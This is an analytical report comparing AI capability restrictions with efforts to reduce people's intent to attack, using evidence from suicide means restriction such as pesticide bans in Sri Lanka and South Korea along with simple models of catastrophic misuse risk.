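# Restricting Means or Treating Causes: What Public-Health Evidence Says About Preventing AI-Enabled Misuse

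## Two ways to prevent deliberate harm

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass death or comparable damage. A common worry is that a chatbot could give someone with murderous plans and little scientific training the kind of help that once required an expert.

People can try to prevent AI-enabled misuse by making AI systems less useful to attackers or by reducing the number of people who want to attack. They can do both, but money and political will are limited, and a government that uses them to police AI models has less of each for, say, psychiatric care or programmes that help people leave violent movements. AI policy has little direct evidence on which strategy prevents more deaths for the same effort. Public health has decades of evidence on a similar choice, mostly from suicide prevention, where some restrictions reduced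 the total number of deaths while others mainly shifted deaths to other methods.

### Means and causes

In public health, means restriction is making a tool or method of causing death harder to obtain or less deadly, without changing anyone's wish to use it. British shops, for example, sell the painkiller paracetamol only in small packs, which limits how much an ordinary household keeps but does not relieve a person's despair. The limit applies to all customers, including the millions who only want to treat a headache. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an overview of 20 systematic reviews, found that pack limits reduced hospital admissions for self-poisoning, while the effect on deaths was mixed.

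Treating causes means reducing the number of people who form or keep an intention to kill themselves or others, or weakening that intention. For example, a doctor treats a cause by treating a patient's depression until the wish to die fades, even if the patient still has the same medicines at home.

Capability restriction applies means restriction to AI by limiting what a model can do, who may use it, or what it will help with. Its value depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools. If a search engine and a library would have served an attacker just as well, restricting the model protects nobody. The restriction's value also depends on whether the developer still controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them privately, so the developer can no longer refuse a request or close an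 account.

### What to count

Suppose a country has 1,000 suicides a year, 300 of them by one method, and a new law cuts the 300 to 100. The number of lives saved depends on what happens to the other 700 deaths. If they stay at 700, the law saved 200 lives. If they rise to 800, it saved 100, and if they rise to 900, it saved none. Deaths by the restricted method fall by 200 in all three cases, so the test of success is total suicides by all methods.

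People can get around a restriction by using a different method (method substitution) or by using the same method at a different place or against a different target (displacement). Steeg and colleagues looked for displacement in suicide rates at nearby sites and for substitution in suicide rates by other methods. In the few studies available, screen doors between a railway platform and the track were associated with fewer deaths at the sites that had them, with no sign of displacement to other sites. This finding does not rule out substitution, because counts of railway deaths do not include people who switched to another method.

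Anyone who judges an AI safeguard by how many requests it blocks can make the same mistakes. If one company's chatbot refuses an attacker, the attacker may put the same request to another company's, which resembles displacement, or may give up on AI and pick a conventional weapon, which is method substitution. Either way, the refusal looks like a success in the first company's records.

### The Misuse Chain

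*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the most useful account of where society can intervene. Anderljung and Hazell both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. They define misuse as intentional and divide it into a sequence of stages, which they call the Misuse Chain.

Someone who wants to use AI to cause harm usually needs more than the AI. In 2021 two researchers showed that a model built for drug discovery could generate a list of more than 40,000 candidate toxins, but an attacker would still need ingredients, equipment and skill to make and spread one. Society can therefore restrict the AI or the other things an attacker needs. Developers can train a model to be bad at dangerous tasks, filter its outputs, check who their customers are, or offer it only through an online service that they can monitor. Governments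 can control the specialised chips that large models require. Outside AI, chemical suppliers can screen their orders, and Anderljung and Hazell think that for toxins such controls probably matter more than anything done to the model.

Next, the actor carries out the misuse, and harm follows by some route. A fraudulent email, for example, has to reach an inbox and fool its reader, so a spam filter can still stop it, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Last, society responds. Courts punish the offender, victims get compensation, and officials change the rules. The paper gives a small example of a rule change. In 2019 a student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho, and partly in response, the US government's comment portal added checks that a human is typing.

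The paper generally does not favour intervening at the first stage, because a restriction on capabilities acts before anyone knows what a particular user will do. A question about how to break into a computer network may come from a thief or from someone whose job is to keep thieves out. Restrictions therefore hinder honest users along with attackers, a problem the paper calls the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It reserves capability restrictions for cases where later measures do too little, where the potential harm is very large, or where the restriction can single out the misuse. Its model case is nuclear weapons, which states try to stop from spreading because defence is hard and retaliation is a dreadful thing to rely on. Catastrophic misuse of AI meets the first two conditions almost by definition, since prosecution cannot undo a mass killing.

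The map leaves out why the attacker wants to do harm. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell's own summary of the paper, describes the first stage as the one in which malicious actors gain access to the capabilities they need. Whatever made them malicious, whether a grievance, an ideology, an illness or a recruiter, comes before that stage, and so does everything this report calls treating causes. Punishment can have some effect that early, because fear of it may keep a person from acting, but the person may still want to attack.

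### Who wants which

AI developers and governance researchers mostly stress limiting access. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2, and in 2023 Anthropic reported that it had begun to test whether its systems could help someone design a biological weapon. Starting with access is partly a matter of convenience, because a company controls its own model but not whether people grow up to hate others. Anderljung and Hazell concede that a determined group might train its own model, but argue that it is still worth reducing the number of people able to do great harm.

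Their critics say that the law should target bad actors and leave tools alone. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, urged the US government to regulate harms rather than the development of models, just as the law forbids using a computer to hurt somebody but doesn't dictate how to build one. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an essay on the firm's site, presents this as the historical norm for technology. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* calls rules on development a "bank shot", a billiards term for an indirect shot, and says rules on harm address the problem directly. The firm also has a commercial interest, which it states openly, in sparing start-ups the cost of audits and assessments. The argument is fairly strong for fraud, the guide's example, because fraud is common, police can investigate it and a court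 can order repayment. It is much weaker for an attack that kills thousands of people and perhaps the attacker too. The firm seems to recognize this in part, since a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* lists punishing harmful uses first among its nine aims and protecting against catastrophic cyber and national security risks third.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, makes a more detailed objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose tool, be it a pen, a computer or a large AI model, incapable of harm, so the only sure way to prevent misuse is to deny the public direct access to the model. He adds that this would give the few companies that keep full access an enormous advantage, and that anybody who wants power badly enough would steal a model or pay to train one, at a cost he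 put at around $100 million. On this view, restriction would not stop the most dangerous people, but it would deny the models to everyone else, including those who would have used them for defence. He proposes instead to hold people liable for what they do with AI and to guard sensitive facilities such as chemical labs.

That last proposal is also means restriction, applied at the laboratory instead of the model. Anderljung and Hazell want restrictions there too, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a similar position in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. When a model writes a persuasive email, for example, it has no way to determine whether the email is for marketing or for fraud.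 Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds that keeping AI from spreading is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads the defences across society. This kind of resilience acts at the harm stage of the chain, so it doesn't treat causes either.

Other writers begin with the attacker's character or beliefs. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) is about people high in narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism, especially those in power, and its main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and others, focuses more on ideology than personality. It describes fanaticism as absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group and a readiness to use any means, and counts it as a major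 driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Althaus and his co-authors call some of their classifications debatable. States and armies did most of the killing on their list, so the paper is more informative about why rulers commit mass murder than about a lone person with a chatbot.

This group only partly makes the case for treating causes. Althaus and Baumann note that malevolence has no established treatment, and they mainly propose a test for it that clever people cannot cheat, so that institutions can keep malevolent candidates out of high office. Such a test would restrict access to power without changing the candidates. The fanaticism essay lists political remedies, such as protecting liberal democracy and reducing polarisation, but concludes that work on AI has more leverage, including control of computing power and better security against theft. *Risks from malevolent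 actors*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that the problem may be among the most important, but that the organisation knows of fewer good openings for work on it than on its top priorities.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a reason for this reluctance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a technology that lets an ordinary individual kill at least a million people, and suggests that halving the number of people who would use it that way might reduce the risk to civilisation by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to bring civilisation down. If each tenfold step in that range is equally likely, a halving covers only about three tenths of one step. Across a range of three to six steps, that is 5 to 10 per cent of the possibilities.

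The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to access limits as well as to treating causes, because stopping half of all attackers reduces the risk by the same small amount either way. The argument is also specific to the collapse of civilisation. Where each attack does a bounded amount of damage, half as many attackers of the same ability means about half as many deaths. Bostrom also allows an exception for the early years of a technology, when only a few specialists can use it and a laboratory can screen the people it hires.

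Each camp has its reasons, and none focuses mainly on reducing the number of people who want to kill. That may be wise, but it may also be that nobody in the debate has examined the evidence closely.

### Suicide as the comparison

Researchers have studied both strategies most closely in suicide prevention. Steeg and colleagues found 179 studies of means restriction from 32 countries. Most are natural experiments, in which researchers study a change they did not assign, such as a national ban, by comparing what happened afterward with earlier trends or with places the change did not affect. Researchers often report the result as an incidence rate ratio, the rate of deaths after the change divided by the rate before it, so 0.5 means the rate halved.

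*Means restriction for suicide prevention* (2012), an influential *Lancet* review by Paul Yip and colleagues, concluded that many people who lose access to one method do not look for another, and that those who do tend to end up with a less lethal one. Because methods differ in case fatality, the share of attempts that end in death, a restriction can save lives even when many people switch methods.

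This literature has weaknesses. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of their 20 reviews as critically low in quality, and six did not examine displacement or substitution. Their main outcome was deaths by the restricted method, and overall suicide rates were a secondary outcome.

Suicide and mass murder are very different acts, and this report does not liken suicidal people to killers. Both involve an intention and a means, and prevention can target either. Even so, lessons from suicide prevention may not apply to mass murder. A suicidal crisis often passes, and a barrier that delays a person by an hour may outlast it. Someone who plans a massacre may persist for months, recruit help and look for a way around every obstacle. Regulators can take a pesticide off the shelves, but no one can recall an open-weight model after release. And a restriction that fails one time in ten still prevents most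 of the suicides it targets, but that failure rate may be intolerable when each failure could kill thousands.

Some of the differences favour restriction. A catastrophic attack needs many things to go right, so the loss of one ingredient may stop it. An attacker who falls back on an ordinary weapon will usually kill far fewer people than he hoped to.

The comparison is therefore a hypothesis, and it is hard to test. Suicide kills hundreds of thousands of people every year, enough for statisticians to measure how a new law affected total deaths. No comparable data exist for catastrophic attacks with AI, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence: trials that measure how much AI helps novices, attempts to defeat models' safeguards, records of smaller attacks, and expert forecasts.

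## When a restriction lowers total deaths: a simple model

Whether taking away a method of suicide lowers total deaths depends on how many people give up when they cannot get it, and on how deadly the replacement is for those who switch. A short formula combines these two factors. Researchers who study AI misuse do a similar calculation, but its assumptions are more likely to hold for suicide than for mass murder.

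### Giving up or switching

Imagine a country with 1,000 suicides a year, 400 of them by one method. (All the numbers here are fictional.) The 400 deaths result from 2,000 attempts, so the method's case fatality is 20 per cent. The government then makes the method unavailable. A share of the 2,000 people, q, make no attempt, and the rest switch to another method.

Deaths among the people who switch equal the 2,000 attempts, times the share who switch (1 − q), times the replacement's case fatality. Dividing by the original 400 deaths cancels out the number of attempts and leaves the share of deaths that come back under another method. The restriction averts the rest:

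Share of the method's deaths averted = 1 − (1 − q) × (case fatality of the replacement ÷ case fatality of the original)

Multiplying this by the method's share of all deaths, here 40 per cent, gives the fall in total deaths.

| Replacement | Share who give up (q) | Deaths among those who switch | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third as deadly | 0.5 | 1,000 × 6.7% = 67 | 667 (down 33%) |
| Twice as deadly | 0.5 | 1,000 × 40% = 400 | 1,000 (no change) |
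| 1.5 times as deadly | 0.2 | 1,600 × 30% = 480 | 1,080 (up 8%) |

If q is the share of people who give up rather than switch methods, the restriction saves lives as long as the replacement is less than 1 ÷ (1 − q) times as deadly as the original. If half of the people give up, the replacement can be up to twice as deadly before the benefit disappears. If only one in five gives up, the limit is 1.25 times.

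*Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* (Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2014) states a similar condition: less toxic pesticides should mean fewer suicides overall, provided people do not take up equally lethal alternatives. The formula's condition is weaker. Even if the replacement is as deadly as the original, the restriction still averts deaths among people who give up rather than switch. It can also avert deaths when nobody gives up. Knipe and colleagues point out that many young people harm themselves on impulse with whatever is at hand, and that whether they survive depends largely on how toxic it is. If nobody gives up (q = 0) and the replacement is one third as deadly, the restriction averts two thirds of the method's deaths without preventing any attempts. In Sri Lanka, deaths by another method rose, but by much less than poisoning deaths fell.

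The formula can make restrictions look better than they are. People who switch to a second method probably have a stronger wish to die than those who give up, so they may die from it more often than its usual users do. The formula also counts everyone who gives up as saved for good, though some will try again later. Few restrictions are complete, and a law that keeps the method from a quarter of the people who would have used it can avert at most a quarter of the method's deaths.

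A treatment that cut suicide attempts by a third across all methods would save 333 lives, as many as the restriction in the first row. A more effective treatment could in principle save more, whereas removing this one method can never prevent more than 400 of the 1,000 deaths. Restricting AI capabilities is limited in a similar way, because it can remove only the risk that AI adds.

### Attempts, success and harm

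The usual model of AI misuse is a multiplication. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, look for a common standard for when an AI model is dangerous enough to need safeguards. For each type of attack they calculate

Expected yearly harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Treating causes lowers the number of attempts, restricting capabilities mainly lowers the probability of success, and defences such as vaccines lower the harm per success. AI can raise any of these three quantities. In Anterola and colleagues' worked example on cyberattacks, AI raises the number of attempts and, on some routes, the probability of success, while the harm per success stays fixed.

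An attacker usually has to get through several stages to succeed. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of passing each stage, given that the attacker passed the earlier ones. With three stages at 50 per cent each, 12.5 per cent of attackers succeed. Halving any one of these probabilities halves that figure, so a defender can work on whichever stage costs least to restrict.

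Some stages have more than one way through, however, so method substitution can also happen within a single attack. An intruder can get into a company's network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a flaw in its software, and is kept out only if both methods fail. If each works half the time, independently of the other, he gets in 75 per cent of the time. Closing one route completely still leaves him a 50 per cent chance, so it removes only a third of the risk.

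The total risk is the sum over all types of attack, so estimating it well depends on having a complete list. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that multiplying everything together in one universal equation hides the differences between pathways, and that we can infer little about overall risk from blocking one pathway until we have checked the others. A more basic problem, according to Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, is that nobody has yet imagined many of the harms that advanced AI could cause. That counts in favour of treating causes, because a restriction has to target a known pathway, whereas a person who no longer wants to kill anyone will not use the unlisted pathways either.

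Halving the number of attempts prevents as much harm as halving their chance of success, because the model multiplies the two. The choice between them therefore depends on what each costs and how large a reduction is achievable. If the same budget could cut attempts by 5 per cent or the chance of success by 50 per cent, the second would prevent ten times as much harm. Reducing attempts would be the better choice if the restriction were easy to evade, or if it stopped so much honest work that the losses far exceeded its budget.

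### Many attackers, one success

Expected harm is an average. For a catastrophe, people also want to know the chance that it happens at all. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows the result when each attempt has one chance in a thousand of success (p = 0.001).

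| Attempts (n) | Chance of at least one success | After halving n | After halving p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

When the risk is small, P is almost equal to n × p, and halving either one halves it. With 1,000 attempts, a halving still takes 24 percentage points off the risk. With 10,000 it achieves almost nothing, because at least one attempt will still almost certainly succeed. A second halving brings the risk down to 92 per cent, a third to 71 and a fourth to 47. With that many attempts, a modest effort of either kind is close to useless, and a society that wanted to be safe would need a very large effort or several at once.

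The row closest to reality depends partly on the length of time considered. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) puts the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at around 1 per cent a year or less, even with AI that is considerably more helpful to novices. Over a single year, that risk corresponds to the top row. Over a century, a risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent, and halving the yearly risk lowers the total to 39 per cent, as in the middle row.

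Even when disaster is nearly certain, a halving can delay it. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) assumes that each person able to end civilisation has the same yearly probability of doing so. The median time until one of them does is about 0.7 divided by the product of that probability and the number of such people. Halving either the probability or the number doubles the median time, however many people there are. The extra years could be valuable if defenders used them to develop vaccines or better detection.

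*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) puts numbers into the same equation. If 180,000 people had the knowledge to create a plague that ends civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, the median wait would be 3.8 years. If creating the plague also took significant capital, and only 2,755 people or organisations had enough, the wait would be 251 years. The one-in-a-million chance is an unmeasured assumption, and the waits vary inversely with it. The 180,000 is also a high estimate. Sotos arrived at about that number by counting people who had written at least five scientific papers on genetic techniques, and he notes that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. The ratio between the two waits is more informative than either wait. If motives stay the same, making the group of able people 65 times smaller makes the wait about 65 times longer.

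This assumes that attempts are independent, but attackers may all face the same obstacle. Suppose there is an even chance that a weapon cannot work for anybody, and that otherwise each attempt has two chances in a thousand of succeeding. The average chance per attempt is still one in a thousand, but the risk of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is 50 per cent, compared with 99.995 per cent if the attempts were independent. An obstacle that holds for everyone limits the risk no matter how many people want to attack. This is probably the best theoretical argument for restriction, but it requires an obstacle that attackers cannot get around.

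### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom is concerned with something like the bottom row. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

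His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Building one requires material that is very hard to produce, which he treats as luck. If ordinary household materials had been enough, nobody could have kept the secret for long, and some people would have used the bomb. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million (more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion) would be ready to destroy a city and could not be deterred.

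Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but considers four ways to protect a world in which it is: restricting technological development, changing the distribution of people's motives, extremely effective policing and stronger global governance. Changing motives is his version of treating causes. He argues that if one attacker is enough to cause catastrophe, reducing the number of people willing to attack doesn't prevent it unless that number reaches zero. He is more hopeful about this approach when only a few states have the weapon, because a change of attitude in two or three governments might remove most of the danger. He thinks restricting materials works for some threats but fails once the ingredients are widely available.

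That leaves him with policing and global governance. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers step in. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He admits that he says almost nothing about the system's dangers, which are enormous. His argument starts from a technology that nobody is known to have, so it does not show that today's world needs such a system.

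*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that extreme cases are a bad guide to policy and that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. Asking for data is reasonable, but a record of past attacks would not show the danger of a weapon that nobody has yet been able to build, so the lack of a trend is only mildly reassuring.

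Ćirković offers a more hopeful reply in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He argues that the residual can change, because experiences and ideologies turn people into would-be destroyers. He thinks totalitarianism is a major cause, so limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalising their followers should shrink the group. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. The example is vivid, but because it is fictional, it isn't evidence of how common this path is. He is surely right that people join and leave the residual. But if one attacker is enough, slowing recruitment mostly delays the disaster.

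### The most persistent few

A country's suicide total counts the deaths of thousands of people, most of them no more persistent than anyone else. If an obstacle stops most of them, it prevents many deaths, and the few who get around it add only a little to the total. The risk of an AI-enabled catastrophe, however, may depend almost entirely on the few people who get around the obstacles.

Suppose 1,000 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster. The risk of at least one disaster is 63 per cent. Now suppose that 999 of them have no chance of causing one and the other is certain to. The average chance is the same, but the risk is 100 per cent, and a programme that reforms the 999 makes no difference. Sotos mentions this extreme case, in which somebody acquires the skills specifically to end civilisation.

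The real distribution probably lies somewhere in between. Righetti used terrorist case studies, a survey of experts and forecasters, and other evidence to estimate how long would-be bioterrorists would persist. Of those who put in a month of effort, he estimates that 32 per cent would last three months and 8 per cent would last a year. As a check, he looked at how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. But the few willing to work for at least a year account for 63 per cent of the successes predicted for attackers with only a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, according to his calculation from the survey's median answers. A hurdle that discouraged everyone else would turn away more than nine in ten of the would-be attackers who put in a month, but leave nearly two thirds of the successes in place. The exact percentages deserve little trust because they are judgements about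 something that has hardly ever happened, but the pattern is plausible.

Harm is also uneven. Deaths from terrorism follow a power law, with very many small events and a few enormous ones. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites an estimate that a biological or chemical attack that kills ten times as many people is only about a third as likely. The paper calls its own extrapolation from this pattern "naive". If the pattern did hold, each tenfold increase in attack size would add about three times as many expected deaths as the one before, so a policy that prevented nearly all attacks but missed the largest would leave most of the expected deaths.

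AI could shift most of the risk from experts to novices. Suppose, again with fictional numbers, that 990 novices each have one chance in 10,000 of success and ten experts each have one in ten. The experts account for 1.0 of the 1.1 expected successes, so stopping every novice would reduce the risk by only 9 per cent. If AI raises each novice's chance to one in a hundred, the novices account for 9.9 of the 10.9 expected successes, and stopping them would reduce the risk by about 91 per cent. Capability restrictions that mostly affect novices therefore reduce risk much more if AI greatly improves novices' chances.

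The number of steps in a task matters for the same reason. *Who Should We Fear More*, a 2020 paper by Sandberg and Nelson, models a biological disaster as a chain of steps attempted by people of very unequal ability. The most likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, a weak actor can quickly become the more likely culprit. Suppose an expert has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step and a novice has a 30 per cent chance. The expert is about 59,000 times as likely as the novice to complete ten steps, but only nine times as likely to complete two. With two steps, ten novices would succeed more often, on average, than one expert.

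Montague (2023) points out, as Sandberg and Nelson themselves did, that their conclusion about which actors are most dangerous may not hold if one step is much harder than the others. Only people who can manage the hard step would then matter, and guarding it would be an obvious priority. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single technical step would stop every attempt, and preferred to think of several imperfect barriers that each stop some people.

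### Are the willing able?

Such attacks may be rare because the people who want to commit them are mostly not the people who could. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the skill. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the expert's ability.

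If he is right, the increase could be sudden. Suppose that 100,000 people have the skill and one in ten million of them is willing, while 100 million people lack the skill and one in a million of them is willing. On average, 0.01 people would be both willing and able. If AI gave the skill to 1 per cent of the second group, that number would rise to about one, roughly a hundredfold increase, even if no one's motives changed.

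*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a similar view. It attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits, holds that many people would be motivated if the means were widely available, and recommends making access harder for poorly resourced attackers. But attacks would be rare whether many people were willing but incapable or hardly anyone was willing, so the short list of past attacks cannot show which is true. AI would make a large difference only in the first case.

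Skill and malice may also occur together more often than Amodei suggests. Righetti assumes the opposite in his own scenario, where trained biologists are more likely than other graduates to try to make a virus. The two views may be compatible, because a person can be less inclined to kill in general but more likely to think of the method he knows. But if people tend to attempt what they think they can do, the number of attempts and the chance of success are not independent. A restriction that makes an attack look hopeless would also reduce the number of people who try it, and an AI system that makes it look easy would increase that number.

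Amodei writes that the best objection to his own fear is that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a project that takes months, even with an AI guiding them. They may also dislike a weapon that could infect them and is hard to aim. He finds this objection too flimsy to rely on, because motives change, some ideological terrorists are very patient, and the wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". Those are good reasons not to count on impatience for safety, but impatience still helps, because an obstacle that discourages nine attackers in ten makes the expected wait for a successful attack longer.

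The model's other weak assumption, which Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, is that the stages are uncorrelated. Righetti gives the example of a surgeon who has just completed ten operations without a mistake. The surgeon is probably good, so the eleventh operation is likelier than average to go well. In the same way, an attacker who has got through the hardest laboratory work is probably more competent or determined than most, and so likelier to manage what comes next. Righetti therefore uses his judgement to raise his estimates of success at the later stages, instead of using the average attacker's odds.

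The number of successful attacks can depend heavily on whether the same people get through every stage. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack with two stages, and 10 per cent get through each. Ten people succeed if the results are independent, but 100 succeed if the same 100 capable people get through both stages. Suppose a safeguard then stops half of the 1,000 at the start. If it stops people at random, it prevents about half of the successes in either case. If it stops only the least capable half, all 100 capable attackers in the second case still succeed, even though the safeguard records 500 blocked attempts.

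## Bans on pesticides and the replacement of toxic household gas

The best natural experiments in means restriction come from countries that removed a common method of suicide nationwide at once. Sri Lanka and South Korea banned some of their most toxic farm pesticides, and more than a dozen countries, including Britain, made household gas far less poisonous. Nobody could get round these changes for long by going to another shop or town, so displacement hardly matters here, but how many people used a different method is still an open question.

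### What would have happened anyway

Researchers have to estimate how many deaths would have occurred without a ban. The simplest method is to compare death rates before and after the ban, but this is misleading if the rate was already changing. A rate that falls by 5 per cent a year for unrelated reasons drops 23 per cent in five years, and the comparison would attribute that drop to a ban passed at the start, even if the ban had no effect.

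An interrupted time series accounts for existing trends by fitting a line to the years before a change, extending it past the change, and measuring how far the real figures depart from it. Rubbo, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* that only five of the 27 studies in an earlier review of pesticide rules had properly accounted for existing trends, compared with six of the nine newer studies in their own review.

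The extended line is a guess, and it gets less reliable the further it runs. A recession, a celebrity's suicide or a new prevention law can change the rate at about the same time as the ban. Changes in record-keeping also complicate the comparison. Sri Lanka's police had no separate category for pesticides until 1997, so researchers count all earlier deaths from poisoning or "other" means as pesticide deaths. When a government phases in a ban over three years, researchers must choose a start date, and their choice can change the result considerably.

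### Sri Lanka

Pesticides account for 14 to 20 per cent of suicides worldwide, or 110,000 to 168,000 deaths a year, according to *Suicide by pesticide poisoning in India* (2020). In Sri Lanka in the mid-1990s the share was about 80 per cent, and the country had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, at 47 per 100,000 people. Many farmers kept pesticides at home.

The government banned two of the most toxic pesticides in 1984, the rest of that class in 1995, and another product soon afterwards. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) reports 3,772 fewer suicides in 2005 than in 1995, a fall of 44 per cent.

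The timing only partly fits the bans. Knipe and colleagues (2014) found that rates began to fall in the early 1980s among people aged 17 to 25, and in the late 1980s among those aged 26 to 35. The 1984 ban may have helped, but the 1995 ban cannot have started either decline. After 1995, rates fell in every age group at the same time.

The age pattern also changed. In the early 1980s the rate for men was highest at ages 21 to 25, but by 2010–12 it rose steadily with age. Young women still had the highest rate among women, but the gap between them and older women had narrowed a lot. Less toxic products would have this effect if impulsive self-harm is most common among the young. Poisoning deaths fell from 42 per 100,000 in the mid-1990s to 11 in 2010–12. Deaths by the main alternative method rose by much less than that, and the rise was greatest among the young.

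Between 2008 and 2011 the government phased out three more pesticides because they were involved in many of the country's suicides. In the main evaluation, the 2017 study, Knipe and colleagues fitted a trend to police figures for 2001 to 2010, projected it forward, and compared it with what happened.

| Method | Rate per 100,000, 2011 | Rate per 100,000, 2015 | Deaths in 2015 compared with the earlier trend |
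|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | 8.5 | 4.2 | 937 fewer (down 51%) |
| Other methods | 9.9 | 10.1 | 394 more (up 23%) |
| All methods | 18.3 | 14.3 | 495 fewer (down 14%) |

The last column does not add up exactly because each row comes from a separate model. The paper is also inconsistent on the middle row. Its text gives 645 extra deaths, or 43 per cent, but the lower figure in its table fits the total better.

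Suicides by all methods fell by 21 per cent from 2011 to 2015. Deaths by methods other than pesticides rose by only 2 per cent, but they had been falling before the ban and were 23 per cent above that trend, which suggests some substitution. The models give about 3,400 fewer pesticide deaths and 1,700 fewer deaths in total over the five years, so substitution offset about half of the reduction in pesticide deaths. Deaths by other methods might have stopped falling even without the ban, in which case the offset was smaller. The estimate also depends on the starting date. If the post-ban period begins in 2008 instead of 2011, total suicides in 2015 are 26 per cent below trend instead of 14 per cent.

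Most of the lives saved were men's, because more men were dying by suicide. In 2015 there were 332 fewer male suicides than expected and 119 fewer female ones. Nearly all of the rise in suicides by other methods was also among men, although the study found no statistical evidence that the bans affected men and women differently.

In *Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka*, Rubbo, Rajapakse and colleagues (2025) found from hospital records that the case fatality of pesticide poisoning halved between 2008 and 2012, while admissions for it kept rising until 2012. The bans seem at first to have saved lives without reducing attempts, which a restriction can do if the replacement is less deadly. Admissions then fell by 58.5 per cent in five years. The reasons are unclear, but the replacement products may have cost more, so fewer households kept any.

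A later round of bans did less good. Between 2013 and 2016 Sri Lanka withdrew four more pesticides for reasons unrelated to acute poisoning. Case fatality then rose slightly, perhaps because people switched to more toxic products still on sale, but it stayed far below its old level. So it matters which products a government bans and which remain on sale. Male suicides have also been rising since 2016, mostly by a method that hospital records do not capture, and nobody has yet established whether delayed substitution is part of the reason.

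### South Korea

South Korea cancelled the registration of the weedkiller paraquat in November 2011 and banned its sale a year later. It acted mainly for health reasons other than suicide, after the European Union had done the same, so the decision was not a response to a sudden rise in suicides. It banned several toxic insecticides at about the same time.

In an early study, *Paraquat Prohibition and Change in the Suicide Rate and Methods*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2015) searched monthly data for abrupt shifts. They found that suicides by weedkillers and fungicides fell by 46.1 per cent in the spring of 2012 and all suicides by 10.0 per cent, and concluded that the ban lowered the overall rate. However, total suicides fell by 26 per 10 million people a month, while those by weedkillers and fungicides fell by only 14, so the ban explains little more than half of the drop even if nobody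 switched to another method.

Other factors must explain the rest, and the paper's candidates include recovery from the 2008 financial crisis and growing public attention to suicide. The paper also reports a rise of 9 per 10 million in other kinds of poisoning, which it treats as substitution. If the whole rise were substitution, the ban's net effect would be about 5 per 10 million, or a fifth of the fall in the total. But the rise began in April 2011, seven months before the first restriction, so at least some of it had another cause.

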